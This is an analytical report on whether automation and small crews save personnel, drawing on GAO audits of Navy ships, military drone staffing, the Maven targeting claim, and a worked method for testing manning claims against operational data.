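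Even the number of sailors assigned to a ship can overstate how many are able to do the work, because some are unavailable for duty and others are not prepared for their positions, according to GAO's *Navy Surface Ships* (2025). In a survey it cites, 63 percent of ships' executive officers, who are second in command, said it was moderately to extremely difficult to make repairs under way with the sailors they had. The backlog of postponed maintenance on surface ships was $1.7 billion in 2021 and $2.3 billion in a later count.

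### Tired crews

In 2017 the destroyers *Fitzgerald* and *John S. McCain* were in separate collisions that killed 17 sailors in total. Navy reviews found that overwork, fatigue and poor training had contributed. The National Transportation Safety Board found that people on watch on both bridges had slept little or not at all the night before.

From a 2020 survey, GAO estimated that 14 percent of officers had slept at least seven hours a day on their latest deployment, and 67 percent had slept five hours or less. The estimates come from 143 officers in demanding watch jobs, with a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points. The sample is too small for precise figures, but many more officers slept five hours or less than slept at least seven.

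Fatigue is a particular problem when automation replaces sailors, because the remaining sailors have to notice when a machine goes wrong. According to Navy data, long periods without sleep can impair people about as much as being drunk. Cutting a crew until everyone is exhausted therefore removes much of the human check that the automation relies on.

Training suffered in the same period. Crews have to be certified in each kind of warfare, and on the cruisers and destroyers stationed in Japan, 37 percent of these certificates had lapsed by June 2017, more than five times the share GAO had reported two years earlier. Smaller crews were not the only reason for the lapses, because those ships had no dedicated training time in their schedules. The investigations show what can happen when crews have no spare hours, but they do not prove that optimal manning caused the collisions.

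### The destroyer with 70 percent fewer people

A ship designed for a small crew should manage better than an old ship that loses sailors, because its designers can choose equipment that needs less attention and arrange the work around fewer people. In 2003 GAO reviewed four ships that the Navy was developing and found that only one programme had set an ambitious goal for reducing its crew. That programme was the DD(X) destroyer, later called the Zumwalt class, which was to have about 70 percent fewer people than the previous class.

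GAO estimated that the smaller crews could save about $18 billion over the lives of 32 ships, or roughly $560 million per ship. This estimate assumed that the Navy's plan would work, so it isn't evidence that it would. The auditors approved of the crew-reduction goal and wanted other programmes to set their own.

The Navy built three of the 32 ships, because the class became much more expensive and fell behind schedule. A saving of $560 million per ship would come to about $1.7 billion for three ships. GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2020) reports that the expected cost of operating and supporting them had grown by $3.5 billion, from $6.8 billion to $10.4 billion (figures are rounded). Programme officials named larger crews as a major reason. They had also planned to have contractors maintain the ships, which turned out to cost far more than expected.

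Those totals do not show how much of the 70 percent cut remained. Some of the growth comes from spreading shared costs, including those of labour-saving equipment, over fewer ships. Suppose such equipment costs $3.2 billion to develop and support, however many ships carry it. Across 32 ships, that is $100 million each, below the $560 million saved on each ship's crew. If only three ships carry it, the cost rises to more than $1 billion each, and the navy loses money even if the equipment works perfectly.

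### The Littoral Combat Ship

The Navy tried small crews on a larger scale with the Littoral Combat Ship, or LCS, a fast warship for shallow coastal water. Each ship has a hull and a mission module, which is a set of equipment for hunting mines, submarines or small boats. GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2014) describes a plan for 40 sailors to run the hull and 15 to 20 more to run the module. An older frigate had a crew of about 170. The LCS would carry no administrative staff, and contractors would fly out to do most of the routine maintenance.

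The first ship, USS *Freedom*, left for Singapore in March 2013 on a ten-month deployment to test the idea. The Navy had already raised the core crew from 40 to 50 after internal studies warned of fatigue. The sailors still averaged about six hours of sleep a day, against a Navy standard of eight, and the engineers averaged less.

The sailors slept no more than crews of 40 had in earlier studies, despite having ten more people aboard, perhaps because the ship kept breaking down. Sailors told GAO that they slept much less when major equipment failed, especially the diesel generators. Navy officials said that nobody at sea really expects eight hours of sleep, and that some sailors prefer free time to sleep. The comparison with the earlier studies is rough because they took place under different conditions.

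Even the crew of 50 had help running the ship. Sailors from the mission module stood watches and helped to maintain the engines. They could do this because the module for fighting small boats has its own boats and so includes engineers. The module for hunting submarines has no engineers, and the core crew did not know how they would manage with it. At least two contractors were also on board at any time. Members of the engineering department said that the ship would not have got under way without them.

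An observer who counted only the core crew would have mistaken other people's work for labor saved by the ship's design. The Navy's analysts were about to make a similar mistake in their study of the right crew size. They assumed that the core crew and the module crew worked separately, as originally planned, and did not account for the contractors' help.

The number of shore staff supporting the ships also grew, from 271 in the Navy's 2011 cost estimate to 862 by 2014. If the 591 extra people served the whole class, they came to about 11 for each of the 55 ships in the original plan, or 18 for each of the 32 then planned. Both figures are larger than the ten sailors added on board.

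After engine failures on two ships, the Navy reviewed the whole programme in 2016. GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2022) describes the changes that followed. The Navy merged the core and module crews into single crews of about 70 and gave each ship two of these crews, which take turns. Previously, three crews had shared two ships. The table leaves out the helicopter crews and assumes that the module crews originally rotated the same way as the core crews.

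| | Original plan | After the 2016 review |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sailors in one crew | 55 to 60 | About 70 |
| Crews per ship | 1.5 | 2 |
| Sailors per ship | 83 to 90 | About 140 |

About 70 people serve aboard the ship at a time, far fewer than on a frigate, but the Navy has to recruit, train and pay about 140. It hopes the extra people will let it keep each ship deployed for longer, so a fair comparison with a frigate would count the people needed for each day on operations.

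The ships would also have to do comparable work. By February 2021, two of the three kinds of mission module were still not ready for the fleet to use. GAO concluded that the Navy had not shown that the LCS could perform its missions, and that the ship would need protection from other warships in combat. The crews of those escorts would offset some of the savings from the LCS's smaller crew.

### Maintenance and training behind a small crew

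The Navy first estimated that each LCS would cost $7.1 million a year to maintain. GAO found in 2020 that the average was $21 million. At that rate, maintenance over the life of the class would cost more than $13 billion above the estimate.

If a sailor costs $100,000 a year, an LCS with 60 sailors on board would save $11 million a year compared with a frigate with 170. The maintenance overrun alone is larger, at $13.9 million. Some of that overrun came from causes other than the small crew, since the engines were unreliable and the Navy had not bought the technical information it needed to repair some of the equipment. But the original estimate assumed that the ships would have both a small payroll and low maintenance costs, and they did not.

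In 2014 GAO's analysis of the Navy's own figures, including the cost of buying the ships, suggested that an LCS might cost as much per year as a frigate or destroyer with a much larger crew. The Defense Department objected that the ships were too different to compare. The estimate was also very uncertain, with only a 10 percent chance that the hull would cost as little to run as projected. Cost experts recommend a 55 to 65 percent chance when setting a budget.

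The Navy has since planned to move maintenance from contractors to teams of its own sailors. Officials expected the teams to take over 95 percent of certain kinds of work on the hulls, but GAO doubted this was feasible. If the work does move, contractor bills will fall and personnel costs will rise, so an audit that counted only one of them would be misleading. At first the Navy would pay twice, because the contractors would do the work alongside the sailors they were training.

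A small crew is also harder to train and replace. Every LCS sailor does several jobs, and the Navy has few others with the same combination of skills. For example, an engineman, who runs and repairs the engines, must also know how to manage hazardous materials. If one sailor leaves, an LCS may lose several skills at once, while a large crew usually has someone else who can cover the job.

The original plan left little time for training on board, so sailors were supposed to arrive fully trained. Some on the *Freedom* did not, and they had to train during the deployment on top of their normal work. The Navy had hoped that simulators would free its ships for operations, but it later planned to keep six of the class's 31 ships, nearly a fifth, to train crews for the 25 that would deploy. Counts of the sailors on board do not reflect this use of ships for training.

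The Navy also made the small crew difficult to change. In 2003 it set the maximum core crew at 50, and the ships would have needed major design changes to accommodate more. That same year GAO recommended that the Navy turn crew-size goals into formal requirements for new ships, and it later cited the LCS as an example of the Navy doing so. A firm limit stops a programme from adding sailors unnoticed, but if the limit is too low, the ship has to operate with too few people.

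### The Ford-class carrier

The aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* is the clearest example of how a projected saving can shrink. The figures in the table come from GAO, except for the middle two rows, which are calculated from GAO's figures by subtraction and division. Costs are in year-2000 dollars.

| | Older Nimitz class | Ford class, first estimate | Ford class, December 2019 estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
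| Total crew | 5,200 | 4,476 | 4,656 to 4,758 |
| Reduction from the older class | | 724 | 442 to 544 |
| Share of the planned reduction left | | 100% | 61% to 75% |
| Yearly operating and support cost | $490 million | $278 million | $391 million |

The first estimate was a reduction of 724 people, and between 61 and 75 percent of that reduction remained by the end of 2019. The Navy had also set a more ambitious goal of 4,000 people, a cut of 1,200, of which only 37 to 45 percent remained.

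The cost saving shrank further than the crew saving, so reporting only the number of sailors would have overstated the programme's success. The Navy had expected each Ford-class carrier to cost $212 million a year less to run than an older one. By 2019 the expected saving had fallen to $99 million, or 47 percent of the original figure.

The crew estimate may also be too low. It came from the Pentagon's testing office, which assumed that the Navy would fill every position on the ship, but the Navy normally expects to fill 95 percent. If the ship needs 4,656 people on board, the Navy has to provide more positions than that to be reasonably sure of getting them, 200 or more by GAO's estimate.

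Adding 200 people brings the total to between 4,856 and 4,958, and leaves 33 to 48 percent of the planned reduction. This comparison is fair only if the 5,200 for the older carriers already allows for unfilled positions. If it doesn't, the older class needs a similar addition, and most of the difference between the two classes is restored.

These estimates all predate the ship's first deployment, so they show how many people the Navy expected to need, not how many the ship actually operated with. About 2,000 of the people are in aviation and other detachments. The Navy could shrink some of these, but the carrier could then do less, so the cut would not count as a manning saving. By most of these estimates, the Ford still needs several hundred fewer people than an older carrier, though the Navy promised a larger reduction.

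### Alarms that sailors would learn to ignore

Automation can fail to save labour even when it does most of what its designers intended, as GAO's account of LHD 8 shows. This large ship, which carries marines and their aircraft, has an automated system that controls 92 percent of the equipment on board. The Navy chose a commercial product to allow a smaller crew.

In March 2009, before the Navy accepted the ship, its inspectors found that the system produced many false alarms. They warned that sailors would learn to ignore alarms, and that the ship would need more people to watch its equipment. The Navy accepted the ship anyway and sent it to the fleet without fixing the problem. On the first deployment, parts of the electrical system overheated and the ship lost power several times. The manufacturer had supplied a general manual written for all its customers, which did not tell the sailors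 enough to repair the system on this ship.

Sailors have to check false alarms as well as real ones. Suppose the system raises 20 alarms an hour and a sailor needs five minutes to check each one. That is 100 minutes of work every hour, so two people have to be on watch at all times. If each stands watch for eight hours a day, the ship needs six sailors just to check alarms. It can use fewer by letting them ignore most of the alarms, but they will then miss some of the real ones.

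Better training would not have helped much. A sailor who expects most alarms to be false may be right, just as an operator would be right to doubt the air-defence classifier, which was correct in only 16 percent of its "hostile" calls. Persuading that sailor to trust the alarms more would only waste time. The Navy had to make the alarms more reliable, and it spent over $90 million repairing the software and replacing parts on LHD 8 and two later ships.

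The Navy's inspectors had foreseen the problem, but only once the ship was nearly finished. Earlier, the programme had relied on the manufacturer's reliability tests. Those tests may have been sound for a commercial ship, but they could not show how the system would behave when connected to a warship's equipment, or how many sailors would have to monitor it.

### Why the estimates were too low

LHD 8 was part of a wider pattern. For its 2020 report, GAO compared early and later estimates of what six types of ship would cost to operate and support. The total had grown 44 percent, from $298 billion to $428 billion. Navy officials said that up to a fifth of the growth came from an accounting change that added more indirect costs, such as health care and child care for sailors.

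In four of the six cases, the Navy's cost estimators started from crew sizes that nobody had verified. The office in charge of building the ship supplied the number, and the estimators treated it as a fixed requirement. They did not consider how costs would change if the automation was less reliable than planned and the Navy had to put sailors back.

Analysts answer that kind of question with a sensitivity analysis, changing one assumption at a time to see how much the result changes. Suppose a new ship has 80 fewer sailors than the old one, each sailor costs $100,000 a year, and the automation costs $3 million a year to maintain. The navy saves $8 million a year on sailors and $5 million overall. The table shows what happens if it has to return 30 sailors to the crew, if maintenance costs twice as much, or both.

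| Sailors put back | Yearly maintenance of the automation | Net saving per year |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | $3 million | $5 million |
| 30 | $3 million | $2 million |
| 0 | $6 million | $2 million |
| 30 | $6 million | Loss of $1 million |

The navy can cope with either mistake alone but not both, and they are likely to happen together because unreliable equipment needs more repairs and more people to watch it. The top row alone does not show this. The Navy's guidance had recommended sensitivity analysis since at least 2004, but its estimators told GAO that they usually applied it only to the cost of buying a ship. They did not apply it to crew size in any of these six cases.

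Shipbuilding offices also had little reason to look for evidence that a small crew would not be enough. They design and buy a ship, and the fleet then pays to run it. By assuming a small crew, an office can present a cheaper ship when it asks for approval. If the assumption is wrong, someone else has to find the extra sailors, usually several years later.

Some of the growth had causes other than crews. The Navy office in charge of the Virginia-class submarine assumed that more than 4,000 parts would need no maintenance during the boat's life, but many of them were failing in service. Other designs created unplanned work. On the last Nimitz-class carrier, the elevators for provisions are too small for a standard pallet jack, so sailors have to unpack the food and stack it by hand.

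The auditors could not compare the estimated total with what the Navy actually spent because of the way the Navy keeps its budgets, and several officials told them that such a comparison was impossible. Much of the evidence about designed crew savings therefore compares an early forecast with a later one. The LCS maintenance bill is an exception, and it was about three times the forecast.

### Whether small crews can work elsewhere

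GAO's audits cover American ships, and not all the problems they describe result from small crews. The Navy used new equipment before it was reliable, sent ships on long deployments far from home, and often left positions empty. A navy that avoided those problems might save money with a small crew. Several navies have tried smaller crews, and a CNA study includes a section on their attempts. The LCS also had a small crew, so a low number of sailors on board would not be enough to show that these attempts succeeded. An analyst would also need to know how much time the ships spend at sea, who repairs them, and how many people support them from shore.

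The same CNA study outlines trials to compare the Navy's usual crews with crews organised like those of the Military Sealift Command, which runs the Navy's supply ships largely with civilian mariners. If similar ships did the same work over the same period with the two kinds of crew, the Navy could see how a smaller crew affects repairs and readiness. The Navy had no such comparison for optimal manning because it cut crews across the fleet while also changing training and maintenance.

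## Staffing of uncrewed vehicles and AI-assisted headquarters

Unlike the Navy's small-crew ships, which still had dozens of sailors, an uncrewed aircraft or boat has no one on board. It does not necessarily save people, though, as the US Air Force found with its Predator and Reaper drones, which pilots fly by satellite link from bases in the United States. General Philip Breedlove, then the Air Force's vice chief of staff, said its biggest manning problem was "manning our unmanned platforms".

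### The 168 people behind a drone patrol

The best-known staffing figures for uncrewed aircraft are about 168 people for a Predator, 180 for a Reaper and 300 for the larger Global Hawk. The Air Force was counting the people needed for a combat air patrol, which keeps one aircraft over an area day and night. A patrol generally needs four aircraft, three near the war zone and one at home for training. Galdorisi, in *U.S. Navy Pushes ‘Edge of the Envelope’ to Enhance USV Autonomy*, quotes Breedlove and repeats the figures in a way that makes it sound as if 168 people fly one aircraft.

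Winslow Wheeler, a defence analyst writing in Time, traced the 168 to a briefing slide by Lieutenant General David Deptula, who was in charge of Air Force intelligence and surveillance. The slide divides the people as follows:

| Group | People | Of whom |
|---|---:|---|
| Mission control | 43 | 7 pilots and 7 sensor operators |
| Launch, recovery and maintenance | 59 | 6 pilots and sensor operators |
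| Intelligence processing | 66 | 14 maintainers |
| Other equipment | 3 | |
| Total | 171 | |

Wheeler noticed that the lines add up to 171, not the 168 shown on the slide. The first three groups total 168, so the slide's figure probably leaves out the last three people. Only 20 of the 171, or 12 percent, fly the aircraft or operate its cameras and other sensors.

The gap between 168 for a Predator and 180 for a Reaper probably reflects little difference between the two aircraft. Wheeler used the slide's figures for the Reaper, and Air Force officials usually gave one number for both. General Norton Schwartz, the chief of staff, raised that number from about 140 to about 170, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Looking for 65 in 2013*. The magazine also reported a later Air Force release that put it at roughly 180.

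Other breakdowns give different totals but a similar pattern. Time's *Manning Unmanned Systems* reports that in 2012 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, counted 76 maintainers and 52 intelligence staff for each Predator patrol, and found that pilots and sensor operators made up less than 15 percent of the total. The jobs listed in The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area for 24 hours* (2015) add up to 212 people, including 77 in maintenance, 39 in leadership and 28 pilots or sensor operators. All of these breakdowns are more than ten years old, so they can't show how many people a patrol needs today.

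The board blamed the high numbers partly on how the drones entered service. The Air Force had rushed aircraft built for demonstrations into war and used them in ways their designers had not intended. When the automation was inadequate, commanders added people to work around it. The designers had also given little thought to which decisions a computer could take over.

If the 168 people each work 40 hours a week, about 40 of them are on duty at any moment. The Air Force's goal of 65 patrols would take nearly 11,000 people.

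### Ten pilots for one seat

In *Staffing for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations*, a study for the Pentagon, Norton (2016), an Air Force officer, explains that the Air Force assigned ten pilots and ten sensor operators to each patrol. One pilot and one sensor operator are at the controls at a time, and the rest allow for shifts, days off, leave, schooling and office duties.

The Air Force planned to have ten crews for each drone patrol but did not always reach that number. Hoagland (2013), in *Manning the Next Unmanned Air Force*, reported that each patrol had eight crews and that the Air Force wanted ten by 2017. Flying a patrol around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or 1,095 hours per pilot with eight crews and 876 with ten. These figures are close to the 900 to 1,100 hours that Air Force leaders gave for drone pilots in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Help for the Crispy RPA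 Force*. Pilots of crewed aircraft flew 200 to 300 hours.

Counting only the crews on patrol also understates how many pilots the drones need. In 2013 the Air Force was flying 61 patrols, which would require 488 pilots at eight per patrol. It had about 1,300 drone pilots, up from about 50 in the late 1990s. The other 800 or so presumably included instructors, people in staff jobs, and pilots who handled take-offs and landings.

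### More flying from each pilot

In 2018 Lieutenant General Steven Kwast, the head of Air Force training, called drones "too expensive in manpower". He said it took ten people to fly one drone, while a squadron of crewed aircraft had a ratio of 1.5 to 1, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AETC Working to Reduce Number of Airmen Required to Fly RPAs*.

This comparison is unfair because the drone patrol's ten pilots keep an aircraft in the air around the clock. If pilots of crewed aircraft fly 250 hours a year, it would take 35 of them to keep a single-seat jet in the air all year. The drone patrol needs only 20 people for the same hours, including its ten sensor operators.

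Cost comparisons also depend on the unit used. Wheeler argued that Reapers were not cheaper to operate than crewed jets, because a patrol of four Reapers cost $20.4 million a year to maintain and operate, against $5.5 million for one A-10 attack jet. But by Wheeler's own figures, an hour of flight cost $3,624 for a Reaper and $17,780 for an A-10. Dividing the yearly costs by the hourly ones shows that the four Reapers flew about 18 times as many hours as the A-10, for less than four times the money. An A-10 carries far more weapons, so the hours are not equivalent in a ground attack, but the Reaper is much better value for watching a road all night.

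Flying drones from home also reduces the number of crews needed. A force that stations crews overseas needs others to replace them when their tours end. Norton notes that most Air Force drone crews don't need these replacements, because they fly from the United States and go home after a shift. The drone workforce still grew, because commanders wanted more patrols. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force went from 33 patrols, before an expansion that began in 2009, to its goal of 65.

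The drones also keep people out of danger. Wheeler describes the Reaper as incapable of defending itself, so it matters a great deal that no pilot dies when an enemy shoots one down. If the 59 people in the launch, recovery and maintenance group all work near the war zone, the other 112, about two-thirds of the total, can work far from it. As with the driverless convoy, that safety is worth paying for even if total staffing stays the same.

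### A shortage that fed itself

The Air Force had trouble finding enough drone pilots. Its vice chief of staff, General Larry Spencer, told members of an Air Force advisory board that it had been flying 65 patrols with the resources for 55, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. To keep the patrols going, 40 percent of the drone instructors were also flying real missions. With fewer instructors available to teach, the Air Force trained fewer new pilots, which made it harder to release the instructors from missions. It was producing 180 drone pilots a year when it needed 300, the magazine reported.

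Training suffered inside the units too. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2015) examined the records of seven Air Force drone units and found that, on average, 35 percent of the pilots had completed the training for all their missions. GAO did not choose the units at random, so the percentage may not hold for the whole force. In all seven of GAO's discussion groups with Air Force drone pilots, participants said their units had too few pilots to allow time for training. The training squadrons at Holloman Air Force Base had only 63 percent of their planned staff.

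Pilots also began to leave. Lieutenant General Robert Otto, who oversaw Air Force intelligence, said that the drone force was losing a net four pilots a month, enough to staff one patrol every two months. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Otto wanted to cut the patrols from 65 to 60 to match the workload to the number of people. The Air Force later flew 60. The force had been keeping up 65 patrols by wearing people out and giving up training, so a planner who looked only at the number of patrols would have thought that staffing was adequate.

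In March 2016, pilots on loan from crewed aircraft held 37 percent of the filled drone pilot positions, according to GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2017). Shortages continued into 2020, despite bonuses and other measures. By May 2024 the Air Force had assigned enough pilots to fill 115 percent of its authorised positions and no longer borrowed them from crewed aircraft. This ended the shortage on paper, but, as with the Navy's crews, the percentage would also rise if the Air Force authorised fewer positions.

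The Army had more trouble training drone pilots than finding enough of them. In fiscal year 2015, 61 of its 73 drone units flew less than half of the Army's yearly minimum of 340 training hours. An Army review that year found that drones had more mishaps per flying hour than other aircraft, and officials said the lack of training had contributed. Pilots who rarely fly also get few chances to learn when not to trust the automation.

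### One crew, several aircraft

The Defense Science Board expected automation to let one operator manage several aircraft. Computers would handle take-off, landing and navigation, while a person supervised and made the important decisions, such as whether to fire. Defense Media Network reports that two successive chiefs of naval operations also wanted one sailor to control several systems.

The Air Force's staffing figures show no such change in the years that followed. Norton's 2016 study still gave ten crews for each patrol, and Kwast used the same ratio in 2018. At any moment, one crew was flying one aircraft. *Air Force Wants to Decrease Manning for Its UAVs* (2018) reported that the service was still looking for ways to use fewer people. GAO listed the inability to fly more than one drone at a time among the Army's obstacles to training. As of July 2024, the Army had not shown GAO a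 revised training strategy that dealt with it.

Even if it had succeeded completely, the "one operator, four aircraft" approach would have saved fewer people than the phrase suggests. Four patrols need 684 people, according to Deptula's slide, and 56 of them are pilots and sensor operators at mission control. The table compares three ways of reducing that total.

| Change across four patrols | People saved | Share of 684 |
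|---|---:|---:|
| One crew flies all four aircraft | 42 | 6% |
| A quarter fewer people in launch, recovery and maintenance | 59 | 9% |
| A quarter fewer people in intelligence processing | 66 | 10% |

The first row also assumes that one sensor operator can watch four places at once. If they can't, each aircraft needs its own, and the saving falls to 21 people, or 3 percent. The fan-out formula covers only the people at the controls, so a large improvement in fan-out may hardly change the size of the force.

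More modest automation has reduced some of the work. Norton explains that the Army needs fewer operators for launch and recovery because its Gray Eagle, a relative of the Predator, takes off and lands by itself. A Gray Eagle company has about 128 soldiers for 10 to 12 aircraft, or 11 to 13 per aircraft, while the Air Force has 168 people for four aircraft, or 42 per aircraft.

Most of that gap has causes other than automation. The Army company does not promise a fixed number of continuous patrols, and drones like the Gray Eagle often send their video to analysts in the United States, who are not counted in the 128. Army operators also deploy with the troops they support, so remote flight protects them less.

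### The Marine Corps doubles its estimate

GAO reported in 2018 that Marine Corps units operating the RQ-21 Blackjack, a small drone, had been deploying with about two to three times as many people as headquarters had estimated. Marine officials said the estimate was based on an outdated idea of how units would use the drone and did not cover the real workload.

By April 2022 the requirement had risen from 9 people per unit to 18. If headquarters had expected 9, the units were using between 18 and 27, so the new requirement matches only the low end of that range. An analyst who used the old estimate to calculate the Blackjack's manning saving would have overstated it by at least 9 people per unit.

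The Navy Department held the Blackjack to maintenance standards written for larger aircraft, which raised the number of people it needed. GAO asked the Navy to examine whether different rules would allow smaller units, but as of July 2026 the Pentagon had not shown that this had been done. Seven of the GAO report's ten recommendations remained open, including one to set clear goals for how many people uncrewed systems should need.

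GAO also wanted both services to consider civilian operators. Norton estimated that the Air Force could save about $26 million over its multi-year budget plan by giving some launch and recovery work to government civilians. Having them fly drones to and from their patrol areas could save another $68 million. The savings come from civilians costing less for the same work. The drones would need just as many operators, though fewer of them would be in uniform.

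### Boats, wingmen and robotics technicians

The Navy plans to buy about 30 medium-sized uncrewed vessels in its first purchase and about 70 over several years, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels* (2026), the transcript of an April hearing. Rear Admiral Derek Trinque, who sets the Navy's requirements for surface ships, told senators that these vessels "require trained professional sailors". Neither he nor the other witness said how many sailors the vessels would need.

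The programme would cost about $6.2 billion, or about $89 million for each of 70 vessels. The witnesses said this covers both buying and running them. The Navy gave no staffing figure, so senators could not tell how much of the money would pay for people or whether the vessels would need fewer people than a crewed ship doing the same work.

Gassler and Trinque's written statement, *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels* (2026), says the Navy is considering vessels that contractors would operate and might also own. A crew count can easily omit contractors' work, as the Littoral Combat Ship showed. Trinque told the senators that the Navy had tried too many new things at once on that ship, and that the new vessels would carry existing equipment in standard shipping containers. That approach should reduce the technical risk, but it doesn't establish how many people will maintain the vessels and their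 containers.

Some of those people may have to be at sea. Gassler and Trinque expect crewed ships to control the uncrewed ones in the hardest combat conditions. Galdorisi points out that every operator or technician aboard a Navy ship needs a bunk, food and administrative support, and providing these takes more people. The uncrewed vessels are also meant to add to the main fleet, so the Navy could need more sailors in total even if each vessel needs very few.

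The Navy has created a new job for this work, the robotics warfare specialist. Keenan (2026), in *USVDIV-32 Advances Unmanned Operations With NATO During BALTOPS 2026*, describes a unit formed early in 2026 whose specialists operate and maintain small uncrewed boats. In a June exercise, they used the boats to play the enemy against allied ships. One specialist said that sending boats instead of people would keep more people safe. The unit's chief specialist expected most Navy commands to need some of these sailors. Keenan gives no headcount, so it is unclear how large this new workforce will be.

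Staffing for the Air Force's drone wingmen is also still only planned. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that a new Aircraft Readiness Unit will maintain the drones and provide them for operations but will not serve as a school. Besides that unit's personnel, a full count would have to include the people who train pilots to direct the drones and any who repair them at forward bases.

The Army has created a job for robotics technicians. The head of Special Forces training says that autonomy on the battlefield demands more than drone pilots and mechanics (Tucker, 2026, *The real job of the Army’s new ‘robotics technicians’ is constant adaptation*). Adapting machines to a changing enemy is hard to include in a workload analysis because nobody can list the tasks in advance. If planners leave this work out, they will repeat the Blackjack mistake.

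### Analysts with too much to watch

Much of the work behind a drone takes place in intelligence centres, where analysts search its video and other data for useful information. The Defense Science Board estimated that about a third of the people supporting Air Force drones did this work. The share was higher for the Global Hawk. An Air Force spokesman said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* that about 160 of its 260 people were imagery analysts. Software that helped analysts could therefore reduce staffing more than software that helped pilots.

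Automation might not reduce the number of analysts, because they were already far behind. Air Force Secretary Michael Donley said drones were collecting data at rates that "vastly exceed what our analysts can fully exploit". This was one reason the Air Force stopped at 65 patrols, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Balancing Act*.

Suppose 60 analysts can examine 20 percent of the video, and new software lets each of them work three times as fast. The force could then cut to 20 analysts and continue to leave 80 percent of the video unwatched, or keep all 60 and examine 60 percent of it. Keeping all 60 may be the better choice, but it saves no positions, so the budget should record the gain as more intelligence and should not reduce personnel funding.

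### Twenty people in place of 2,000

A widely repeated claim about Maven, the AI-enabled system that US forces used to choose targets in Iran, is that about 20 people using it matched the work of a targeting cell of about 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That would be a much larger reduction in staff, with each person doing the work of 100. The claim is best treated as unconfirmed unless its supporters can show how they arrived at both numbers and what work they compared.

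The two numbers may not count the same jobs. The 2,000 could include people who collected and analysed intelligence, while the 20 could be only those at the Maven screens. A Reaper patrol takes 14 people if the count stops at the pilots and sensor operators in mission control, and 171 in a wider count, a twelvefold difference without any change in technology. A fair count for Maven would also include the engineers who maintain the software and the analysts elsewhere who supply its data.

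For a fair comparison, the two groups would also have to do the same work. Proposing 100 targets in an exercise is much less work than finding 100 in a war, checking each one for civilians, getting a commander's approval and assessing the damage afterwards. A small team could propose as many targets as a large one and still depend on hundreds of other people for the rest.

The comparison should also include accuracy, given the allegations of over-reliance on AI in the Minab strike. Suppose the 20 people propose 100 targets a day but make more mistakes than the old cell did, so the commander orders an independent check of every target. If each check takes one person two hours, the checks add 200 hours of work a day. That requires 25 more people on eight-hour shifts, which increases the team from 20 to 45.

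A team of 45 would still be tiny next to one of 2,000. Even if a full count found that the work took 200 people, the army would need 90 percent fewer than before. The claim is well worth testing because it could be badly exaggerated and the saving could still be larger than any of the ships or drones achieved.

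## How to test a manning claim against operational data

A claim like the one about Maven's 20 people can be tested once its supporters say what work those people will do and how much of it. For example, suppose a navy unit of 100 people patrols a coast with uncrewed boats. New software classifies ships in the boats' camera footage as harmless or suspicious, and its supplier says that 70 people can now do the unit's work.

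### Writing the claim and fixing the baseline

A manning claim should give the number of people, their output, the conditions and the date, so that operational data can prove it wrong. "Seventy people can do the work of 100" is too vague for that. A better version would be "From January 2028, 70 people will run 300 patrols a year in the same waters, in every season, and identify at least the same share of suspicious ships as the unit did in 2027." If the supplier expects anyone outside the unit to help, the claim should include them too.

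The unit then needs to measure its labour and output in 2027, before the software arrives, as a baseline. Official staffing figures are a poor substitute. GAO's audit *Space Force* (2026) covers five units whose staffing requirements were recounted. One unit's requirement rose from 104 people to 154, and another's fell from 361 to 270. The total for all five hardly changed, from 1,252 to 1,250, but the old figure for each unit was off by between 13 and 48 percent. If the Space Force had installed new software in the squadron whose requirement fell from 363 to 315, it could easily have credited the software with saving 48 people when the only change was a new count.

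Analysts should also use the same method to measure staffing needs before and after a system is introduced. In 2023, one Space Force command found a shortage of nearly 2,000 military personnel. Two years later, leaders reassessed its units using crew ratios and put the shortage at several hundred.

The baseline has to include the number of people as well as the number of positions. Space Force personnel filled 75 percent of the service's required positions in fiscal year 2025. If the patrol unit had 75 people in its 100 positions, cutting the requirement to 70 would remove five people.

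The navy will learn more if it has all 100 people use the software for several months before removing 30 of them than if it removes them on the day the software arrives. The delay lets the unit see how many hours the software frees, and lets the navy later separate the effect of the software from the effect of the smaller crew.

### Counting everyone who does the work

Suppose the navy cuts the unit to 70 people. It also adds 12 posts on shore to maintain the software and review images, and hires 8 contractors to repair the boats. The remaining 70 people each work 6 more hours a week than before. Together they work 420 extra hours a week, which equals the work of six people at the unit's normal 70-hour week.

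| Source of labour (invented case) | People |
|---|---:|
| Still in the unit | 70 |
| New shore posts | 12 |
| Contractors | 8 |
| Extra hours (420 / 70) | 6 |
| Effective total | 96 |

The saving is 4 percent, not 30 percent. The navy now pays only 90 people, a saving of 10 percent, but this lasts only as long as the 70 keep working 76-hour weeks.

The result is different when measured in hours instead of people. The old unit worked 7,000 hours a week. If the shore staff and contractors work 40-hour weeks, the new arrangement takes 6,120 hours, or 13 percent less. A navy that struggles to recruit will care more about the number of people, so whoever makes the original claim should state whether it refers to people or hours.

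Even the 4 percent saving depends on the unit doing as much work as before. If it postpones 140 hours of maintenance every week, it is leaving two people's work undone, and the effective total is 98 people. If it keeps up with maintenance but runs 285 patrols a year instead of 300, it would need about 101 people working at the same rate to match the old output. The trial therefore has to record postponed maintenance and completed missions as well as hours worked.

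The test should record sleep as well as working hours, because a crew can hide a shortage of people for months by sleeping less. One model is the Navy's 2018 study of life on board, which, according to GAO, divided the 168 hours of the week into work, training, meals, sleep, personal time and other activities. Observers should check a sample of the sailors' diaries, because sailors who know the official limit may write down the hours they are supposed to work rather than their actual hours.

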